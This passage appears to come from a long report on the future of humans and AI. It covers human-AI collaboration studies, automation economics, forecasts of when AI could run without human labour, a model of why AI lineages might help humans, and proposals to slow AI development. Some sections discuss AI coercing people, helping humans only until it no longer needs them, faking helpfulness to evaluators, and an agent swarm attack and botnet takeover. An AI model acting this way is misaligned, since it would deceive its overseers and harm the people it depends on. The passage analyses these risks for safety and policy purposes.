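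Many people could also lose influence even if humans keep control of AI. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still direct the work but a company of 100 can do what used to take 10,000 or even 100,000. Those 100 people would have more influence than any staff of that size has ever had, while the people whose work they no longer needed would have less.

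## Do humans still add anything once machines perform better?

A person who is worse than a machine at a job can still help by catching some of its mistakes. Chess players were among the first to try this. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998 and drew it 3–3. Players later called these human-computer teams centaurs.

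### The rise and decline of the centaur

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers and four chess engines. In the final, they beat a Russian grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

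Their knowledge of chess can hardly explain the win, so they were probably better at running the engines and choosing between them. Better hardware alone was not enough. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra failed to get past the main tournament.

The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams, in which humans play with the help of engines, with 849 by engines alone. The team performances date from 2005 to 2008, the best years for such teams. The paper evaluates the moves with a later engine, Stockfish 4. Teams had 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, but slightly less than half of the top performances when ranked by the size of their errors.

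Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams to see where an advantage could come from. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against a fixed opponent and Leela alone 0.35. The team averaged 0.50 with a very strong engine as manager, and 0.54 with a manager that had only learned which partner to trust in which positions. Knowing the partners' strengths therefore helped the manager more than skill at chess did, which fits the amateurs' success in 2005.

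The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. The team still gained a little with the first, but neither manager gained anything with the other two. An ideal manager, which could look ahead using the opponent's own program, still found positions in which Maia, the weaker partner, had the better move, but the realistic managers could not identify them. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

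Humans have kept a role longest in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and take days over a move. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, argues that people still direct the play. His best example is a bishop move from a 2017 game. Engines rejected the move for days because it seemed to lose a piece, but Edwards had written a book about the sacrifice that made it work. When he started his engines from a position a few moves later, they evaluated the position as winning for him.

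Edwards's contribution is hard to separate from that of his equipment. His two servers can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he blames Russian players' poor recent results mainly on sanctions that cut them off from such hardware. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says his 2017 game belongs to a period that ended when engines adopted neural networks. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be to exploit tiny advantages through very long manoeuvres. He tried this in the final of the 32nd world championship, which he won, but his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which makes a game a draw under the rules.

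One of the 17 finalists seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 16 played 120 games against one another, and 116 were draws, according to the results Edwards prints. Edwards won one of the other four because his opponent made a clerical error in entering a move. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one ordinary win among the 120.

These draws suggest that the humans had very little left to add, though they can't show how an unattended engine would have done, because every finalist was a human with engines. However, chess performance has a ceiling. If the starting position is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, nobody can improve on an engine that never makes a losing mistake. Medicine and engineering have no such ceiling, so people might keep adding something there for longer.

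### Experiments on other kinds of work

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared each human-AI combination with the human alone, and with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. It measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

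On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Compared with the better partner, they did worse at choosing between given options (−0.27) and seemed to do better at creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain may have been chance. Relative ability mattered more than the type of task. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both partners (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

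One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same set-up. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the collection, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

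Deciding when to overrule an AI is hard, and as the AI improves, people have fewer mistakes to catch and more trouble recognising them. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, they would disagree about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in about 70% of those disagreements. To improve on the AI, people would have to pick the right side more often than that, but the combined score implies that they did so about 60% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would have to pick correctly in more than 94% of disagreements, and even perfect choices would add less than three percentage points to its accuracy.

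In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a similar analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of experiments with generative AI, such as language models and image generators. Almost all the studies are new, but the pattern is the same.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
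| Results behind the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The larger loss in 2026 does not show that collaboration has got worse. The margins of error overlap, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Both analyses may also slightly overestimate the loss, because they compare the combinations with the better of two measured scores, which is more likely to have benefited from luck.

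In the newer experiments, AI helped people most on tasks where it was stronger than they were. A manager who cared only about performance might leave people out of those same tasks. But the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and it does not report results by model generation. It is therefore better evidence about the language models of the past few years than about the agents of late 2026.

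The analysis is itself a collaboration between people and AI. OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked samples of their work. The three researchers set the criteria, checked 30 papers at each stage and took responsibility for the conclusions. They did not test how well the models would have done without them.

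### Who should do what

Most of these experiments had the person and the AI work on the same decision. Only three in the 2024 collection gave them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three over the better partner alone (0.22) could easily have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not. The studies may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause, but economists have good reason to expect it to help.

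Suppose a machine can make 10 designs or do 20 reviews in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or do 10 reviews. The machine is better at both. However, it gives up half a design for each review it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in reviewing.

If every design needs one review, the machine alone can finish about 6.7 reviewed designs in an hour, by designing for 40 minutes and reviewing for 20. If the person helps with the designing, the two finish about 7.3. If the person does all the reviewing, the machine can design the whole time and they finish 10, which is 50% more than the machine finishes alone, even though the person is worse at both tasks.

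But the owner could also get 10 reviewed designs by running the machine for another half hour. The person's hour replaces half a machine-hour, so an employer who can rent more machines will pay at most half the price of a machine-hour for it. The person can earn up to $30 an hour if a machine-hour costs $60, but only up to $2 if the price falls to $4, which may be less than they need to live on. The cost of giving them a desk or explaining the work to them would reduce their pay further.

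Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a hopeful version of this argument, in which even an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants might trade with people because its time has other uses. Comparative advantage shows that such trade could be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to eat. That depends on how scarce machine time is. Companies can copy software far more easily than they can build the chips and power stations needed to run it.

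### An economy that would not miss its workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth would stall without it, and "supplementary" if growth would continue. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work as a person.

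The design example works the same way. As long as there are at least as many machines as people, each machine-hour adds about 6.7 reviewed designs and each human hour about 3.3. People account for a third of the output when there is one machine per person, but only 0.5% when there are 100, though each person still adds as much as before. Restrepo likewise finds that workers' share of national income approaches zero. This can happen without wages falling, because the rest of the economy can grow faster than wages.

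Some supplementary work may stay human in this economy because computing power has more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated". Millions of people could therefore have jobs long after AI had stopped depending on them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion* that Restrepo's predictions concern a world with abundant computing. Human work could be worth much more while chips and electricity remain scarce.

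The economist Charles Jones, whose growth model Cunningham and colleagues adapted, starts from a different assumption in his work on weak links. In 2011, he used weak links to help explain why some countries are much poorer than others. If production depends on a chain of steps, a problem with one of them can ruin the result, so a factory with excellent machines still produces little without reliable electricity. In the case of AI, the weak links are the necessary tasks that machines still do badly.

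In a simple version of such an economy, total output follows Amdahl's law, so the part of the work that stays human limits it. But this also makes the human part more valuable. Let *p* be the machines' original share of the work, and *s* the number of times more productive they become. If pay reflects what each part adds to output, the human part's share of income is

(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

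With *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, this share rises from 20% to 71%. Restrepo's result differs because he assumes that machines eventually take over every necessary task, while in this example humans keep doing one of them.

Both could describe the same economy at different times. Pay for reviewing designs might rise for years while machines take over the other work, then fall to the cost of computing once machines can review designs too. High pay would therefore be a poor sign that a job is safe from automation.

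### What people contribute by being human

Reviewing is a skill, so a machine may learn it, but other contributions depend on who makes them. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that a machine that outperforms people at many tasks is not superhuman, just as a cheetah is not a superhuman runner. A parent who plays with a child is not looking for the most efficient solution to a problem. Vallor also cites her fellow philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote that people came to value cooking more after the microwave oven made much of it unnecessary.

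Vallor relies partly on the claim that AI systems have no consciousness or feelings, which some philosophers would not accept for all future systems. The cooking example does not depend on that claim. Someone who wants a meal that a friend cooked will not accept a better one from a machine. Similarly, people still watch human chess championships, although engines play better.

The price of a machine-hour does not limit what people can earn from work that provides something a machine cannot. But their customers need money to pay them, and if workers earn only a tiny share of national income, most of that money will have to come from people who own machines or receive public payments.

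### Influence or a formal role

Cooking can give people an income and a purpose, but it gives them no say over what AI systems do. They might get that say from roles in which they consent to decisions, take responsibility for them or state what they want. Such a role gives someone influence only if a different answer from them would change what happens.

A patient's consent to an operation usually gives the patient influence, because the surgeon has to stop if the patient refuses, despite knowing far more about the operation. Website users usually gain no influence from being asked to agree to terms of service, since anyone who refuses only loses access and the terms stay the same for everyone else.

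Holding a person accountable for an AI system's decisions may or may not add anything to them. An official who has to sign 400 of the system's decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and can do little except agree. More time would not help if a superior replaced anyone who refused too often. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The player whose clerical error gave Edwards a win was in a slightly similar position, because he was responsible for the move but contributed only the error if his engines had already found a good move.

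The case for human input is stronger when the question is what people want. Whether a hotel review is fake does not depend on what the participants in an experiment think, so letting them overrule the AI can make the answer worse. Residents asked whether they want a new road cannot be wrong in that way. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for something similar when they write that comparing a human-AI combination with the person alone can be useful where full automation is impossible for ethical reasons, or where the AI does not share human values.

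A machine might still predict the residents' answer so well that asking them seemed unnecessary. If the town replaced its vote with the prediction, residents could no longer change the outcome by changing their minds. Officials would also need to ask residents sometimes to check that the predictions were still accurate. A small survey could be enough for that, and a government that did not care what residents wanted would not need to ask at all.

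A refusal is also effective only if it causes someone a loss or someone enforces it. Workers often have leverage because their employer loses money when they strike. But in the example with 100 machines per person, a strike by every human worker would reduce output by only half a percent. People would then have to rely on laws, votes and ownership of the machines, which protect them only if whoever controls the machines complies.

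## When could AI systems maintain themselves without humans?

The example with 100 machines per person assumed that the machines would keep running during a strike. Today's AI systems would soon stop, because people generate their power, make their chips and replace failed parts.

The idea that machines' dependence on people protects people dates from 1863. In a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, now in the collection *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, Samuel Butler predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought machines would treat people kindly because they would need human help, for instance to make new machines.

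Butler saw that the mutual dependence between humans and machines might not last. The Marginalian (2022) quotes him as saying it would continue "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". He also didn't think people should rely on the machines' kindness. According to Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, his letter calls for a "war to the death" against every machine. His comparison with horses is also weaker now, because lorries have taken over their work.

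### What AI needs from people

| Need | What people do now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mine quartz, make silicon wafers, and run the factories that turn them into chips | Machines that can do all of this |
| Power | Build and run power stations and the grid | Machines that can build and run them |
| Repair | Replace failed parts, cables and cooling equipment | Robots that can repair the hardware and one another |
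| Capital | Invest in data centres and pay for AI services | AI systems that own enough to pay their own way, or take what they need |
| Legal permission | Approve data centres and decide what AI may do | A change in the law, or nobody able to enforce it |

If every human died, AI would still need chips, power and repairs, but it would no longer need investors or permits, because nobody would be left to demand payment or refuse permission. While people are alive, machines might be able to do all the physical work and still need permission to do it.

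### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) proposes a test that covers only physical needs. It asks whether an AI population, with its machines, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

A population of AI systems maintaining itself without humans would first have to keep the power on and replace worn-out equipment. It could add copies for a while without new hardware by making its software more efficient. After that, it would have to mine very pure quartz, manufacture chips, and construct buildings and power stations. To keep growing in the long run, it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

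The test therefore depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. Suppose AI could run every power station but people still ran them. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, because companies will want to automate their own supply chains. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026, she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

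An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself without humans would also destroy itself. But Cotra points out that AI could take control earlier by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work. AI's need for human labour would therefore protect people from extinction more than from losing their freedom.

### How much output would be lost

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra makes the test gradual by asking how much an industry's output would fall if humans stopped working in it. In farming, as in every other major industry, the answer has always been 100%. Tractors make farmers much more productive, but they would just sit there if no human could do any farm work. Cotra names three thresholds:

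- **Adequacy:** machines produce at least something by themselves, so the loss is less than 100%.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise without humans, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

She thinks machines have already reached supremacy in chess. Humans and machines make each other more productive, so the loss from removing humans and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%.

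Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, but that the agents would probably get badly stuck within weeks if humans stopped working on it now. The study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, gives this some support. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from much less data, so automating production would mainly require installing it and building enough robots.

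Adequacy in production would not quite make AI self-sufficient. Suppose that a fifth of all chips fail each year, and that factories with human workers add new chips equal to 60% of the existing stock. Without humans, the factories would have to make at least a third as many chips to keep the stock from shrinking. If they made only a tenth as many as before, production would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but the AI population would still decline.

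### Robots, skills and supply chains

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks Cotra's dates are far too early. In their 2026 *Asterisk* debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that AI would never become self-sufficient.

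Lee's main evidence is how slowly working machines have spread. Six years earlier, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that the cost of repairs and human labour left too little profit. He also mentions Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

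Robots that could run the whole AI supply chain would have to be much more versatile. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands, which can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and the durability of human bodies, which can work for decades. An expensive prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies, and that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids.

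These forecasts depend heavily on how many robots the AI population needs. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 good humanoids in the first year and double production every year. The total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the 14th and a billion in the 17th. Cotra's ten years would be enough if about 10 million robots could do the work, but not if it took the 100 million to a billion that Lee mentions. If each robot lasted only a week, 100 million would not be working at once until the 20th year, and few customers would pay for such robots in the meantime. Lee doubts that the doubling can begin until somebody builds a much better robot.

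He also expects people to remain useful alongside cheaper, specialised robots. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a job if someone brings it the parts, so companies may automate 95 to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. These people would have to be in many places, because a mine in Chile needs workers on site. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She asked whether a thousand unskilled workers, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from AI through earpieces, might one day be enough. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, though he was unsure.

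The number of workers AI needs also affects how well that need protects people. Millions of workers in many countries would be hard to coerce, but if AI needed only hundreds or thousands, Cotra notes, a few coerced people or willing defectors could keep it running.

Making chips requires skills that nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies can profit from training AI in these skills, since the factories cannot keep up with demand for AI chips. She also expects AI to get better at working things out from textbooks and by trial and error.

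Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the profit motive is weaker for obscure suppliers further up the chain. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that learn many physical tasks together, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing together. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends on physical skills generalising about as easily as text skills, and the debate included little evidence that they will.

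Robots may not be the only way for AI systems to maintain themselves. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody can build one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

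The two largely agree on what would settle the question. Lee will watch the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots, and a rapid increase in their number would make him expect self-sufficiency sooner. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track each year how many people it still needs.

### A model of mutual dependence

Butler assumed that machines that needed people would treat them well. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao, who work on finance and evolution at MIT, use a mathematical model to examine when that would be true.

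The model's basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances that share the same inherited behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. They earn resources that pay for more instances in the next cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. An instance does not have to want to reproduce, because any behaviour that leads to more copies will become more common anyway. Each cycle works as follows:

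1. A share *f* of the lineage's instances are "aligned", meaning that they provide a service to humans at a cost of a fraction *c* of their resources. The others are "self-directed" and use everything to make more instances.
2. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*).
3. With probability *p*, there is a shock instead, such as a power shortage or a fault in the parameters that all the instances share.
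4. After a shock, humans restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Restoration by humans adds *h* successors, and every instance also leaves *a* successors without human help.

Helping humans is therefore a kind of insurance. It costs something in every normal cycle and pays out after a shock. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

*G*(*f*) = *p* ln[*a* + (1 − *s*)*h* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *fc*)]

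The first part covers shocks and the second covers normal cycles. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a lineage that falls to zero once cannot recover, no matter how fast it grew before.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, shocks occur in 5% of cycles, helping costs 10% of resources, and humans always restore the right instances. A self-directed instance leaves two successors in a normal cycle, human restoration gives one successor, and AI cannot restore itself. The formula becomes

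*G*(*f*) = 0.05 ln *f* + 0.95 ln[2(1 − 0.1*f*)]

| Aligned share | Size after a normal cycle | Size after a shock | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 times | 0 | Dies out |
| 10% | 1.98 times | 0.1 times | 71% |
| 50% | 1.90 times | 0.5 times | 78% |
| 100% | 1.80 times | 1 times | 75% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. The half-aligned lineage does best in the long run. After 100 cycles with five shocks, it is about five times as large as a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size.

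### When helping humans stops paying

In general, the aligned share that grows fastest is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. In the example, *p*/*c* is 0.5 and the other terms are zero.

The second term reflects human mistakes. If people restore the right instances only 80% of the time, the best aligned share in the example falls from 50% to about 18%, and if they do so less than about 74% of the time, it falls to zero. So people could choose much better than chance and still give AI no reason to help them.

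AI's ability to restore itself has a similar effect through the third term. Even if humans never made a mistake, AI would no longer benefit overall from helping them once self-restoration was 53% as effective as human restoration. If shocks occur in only 2% of cycles, that limit falls to about 20%, and humans have to be right at least 86% of the time for helping them to be worthwhile. More reliable data centres would therefore weaken the incentive to help people, because AI would need rescuing less often.

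Lo and Zhao describe two ways AI might pass the limit. A lineage can invest in its own repair equipment, and as soon as this gives more protection for the same cost, the optimal aligned share drops straight to zero. The AI population can also outgrow the people who repair it. If a fixed number of technicians must maintain more and more data centres, each instance gets less help on average, even if robots don't improve. Software patches avoid this shortage because one patch can fix any number of copies.

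People may also stop judging AI carefully, because doing so takes effort and even those who make no effort benefit from better-behaved AI. In the model, if the benefits are shared equally, careful people reproduce more slowly than the others and eventually disappear. If they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, careful judgement can survive, but only once enough people practise it.

The point holds even if people do not inherit the habit. A company that pays to audit its AI suppliers makes them behave better for its competitors too, so each company has a reason to leave the audits to others. Governments often deal with such problems by making everyone contribute, as when taxes pay for food inspectors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions.

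### Whether some help is enough

An AI population could help humans somewhat and still harm them overall. In the model, aligned instances make the human population grow and self-directed ones make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong per instance and have no upper limit, more than half of the instances must be aligned for humans to survive alongside an AI population that can outgrow them without their help.

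Suppose that in the earlier example AI can restore itself 30% as well as humans can restore it. The best aligned share is then about 21%. Even a lineage that got no human help would grow by about 82% per cycle. The human population eventually falls to zero, even though about a fifth of AI instances still help people.

Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, however, AI can't drive humanity to extinction if it cannot restore itself at all and human repair capacity shrinks with the human population. As people became fewer, each shock would destroy more of the AI population, and the remaining AI would do less harm. Butler was therefore partly right about complete dependence. It can keep people alive even when it doesn't give machines enough reason to be kind.

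Lo and Zhao also simulated a race in which AI could restore itself and a growing human population could repair more of it. Humans won within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs with the same starting conditions. In one run that humans won, AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run that they lost. The five shocks gave people time to grow in number.

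People can reward helpful AI in normal cycles, without waiting for failures, by paying for its services. If aligned instances gain at least as much from this as they lose by helping, full alignment grows fastest. In the example, a reward of 10% would be enough if people always rewarded the right instances. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, because AI companies already depend on paying customers. But customers may also pay for flattery or for products that are bad for them, so the result still requires people to recognise what helps them.

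Punishment is less reliable. Suppose that evaluators misjudge 10% of instances, that helping reduces an instance's successors by 10%, and that an instance can always pass as helpful by giving up 15% of its successors. Helpful instances then multiply fastest only if the penalty for seeming self-directed is between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. If the penalty is smaller, instances that ignore humans multiply faster, and if it is larger, fakers do, because helpful instances lose too many successors to wrongful penalties. The upper limit depends on the assumption that evaluators never catch fakers, so better detection would raise it.

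Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of parameter values for AI that could not restore itself. Only 2.4% of them produced enough alignment for human survival. A normal-cycle reward of 20% raised that share to 36.4%. These figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows how common large AI failures will be or how well people will judge AI.

### The assumptions behind the model

The half-aligned lineage does well because its instances choose independently, so whenever a shock comes, some of them have already helped people. The coordinated intrusion at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that instances would choose independently. If all instances in a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, full alignment would stop being the best policy in the example once self-restoration was 16% as effective as human restoration.

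The model also mostly assumes that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever grows fastest. In one simulation of what happens when human control ends, this adjustment took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to nearly finish. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, far longer than Cotra expects AI to take to become self-sufficient. So over the next few decades, deliberate choices by developers, and perhaps by AI systems themselves, should matter much more than slow selection. The incentives in the model could still influence those choices, since a company can see which AI is growing fastest.

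Finally, Lo and Zhao define alignment by an AI's behavior rather than its goals. A capable AI might help people while it needed them for repairs and plan to stop afterwards. The model doesn't represent such planning, although it does show when stopping would benefit the AI.

### Hendrycks on unstable symbiosis

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a gloomier conclusion without a mathematical model. He argues that competition between companies and between armed forces favours AI that spreads in ways that harm people, whether or not anyone intends this. AI systems might return people's help while people still had something to offer, but he expects this to stop once AI was far more capable, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

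Hendrycks acknowledges that unequal partnerships exist in nature. Reef corals shelter algae and give them what they need for photosynthesis, and the algae pass on up to 90% of the organic material they make. He expects a similar partnership between humans and AI to be unstable because AI would work more efficiently without people. Developers could make AI depend on human wellbeing to function properly, which might help for a while, but he thinks AI might eventually evolve a way around this.

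In Lo and Zhao's model, efficiency alone does not determine which AI lineages do best. Helping people makes a lineage less efficient in every normal cycle, but can still benefit the lineage overall if it needs people after a failure. People do not have to be as capable as AI, as long as they can make a repair that it can't. However, the model mostly supports Hendrycks's view of what happens once AI can repair itself.

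Hendrycks also expects people to depend increasingly on AI. A system that runs a power grid or a bank is hard to switch off, so the systems that survive will tend to be the ones people cannot do without. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao similarly find that as AI failures become rarer, people benefit less from keeping the skills they would need to manage without AI. People could therefore become more dependent on AI even as it becomes less dependent on them.

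The fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, Licklider's example of symbiosis, have stayed together partly because neither can produce a substitute for the other. But companies are trying to build substitutes for human workers. If these can do all the physical work, AI will depend on people only where a law or an owner requires it, and only while someone can enforce that requirement.

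## What each view implies for the relationship between humans and AI

The three views imply different laws because they differ on what has to be made safe. The successor view focuses on the goals of the first AI system that people can no longer correct. The embedded view puts more weight on the institutions in which people and AI systems work together, and the many-systems view on the terms on which a huge population of AI systems deals with people.

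### Halting development

On the successor view, failure would be permanent because people could not retrain a system that had already defeated them, whereas they can usually learn from a bad law or a faulty product. In a good outcome, the superintelligence's goals would leave people free to live as they choose, even if it did all the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to give a system such goals, so they want governments to stop anyone from trying. Their book proposes a treaty under which international inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, where "large" might mean more than eight of the best chips from 2024. Governments would also ban research into more efficient training, because it would let people do more with fewer chips. They would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time this gains to make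 human researchers more intelligent, which resembles the outcome Vinge hoped for.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress.

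President Trump, by contrast, had told the United Nations the day before, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term already had a specific meaning.

### Slowing it down

Many people inside the AI companies prefer a milder approach. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 of their employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They ask for the ability to slow down but don't say when anyone should use it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than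 good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should already be improving their models more slowly. He thought progress had become drastically faster since about that summer because AI was contributing to its own development. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

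In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is close to Collier's objection to Yudkowsky and Soares.

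His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, as government supervisors sometimes do in banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. The third step looks hardest. Alberto Romero,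 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

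Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that these waiting periods were too short. They would allow four to six generations of models a year. A minimum wait would, by Ord's argument, rule out infinite growth in a finite time. But if each generation doubled algorithmic efficiency, efficiency would still grow 16-fold to 64-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold before.

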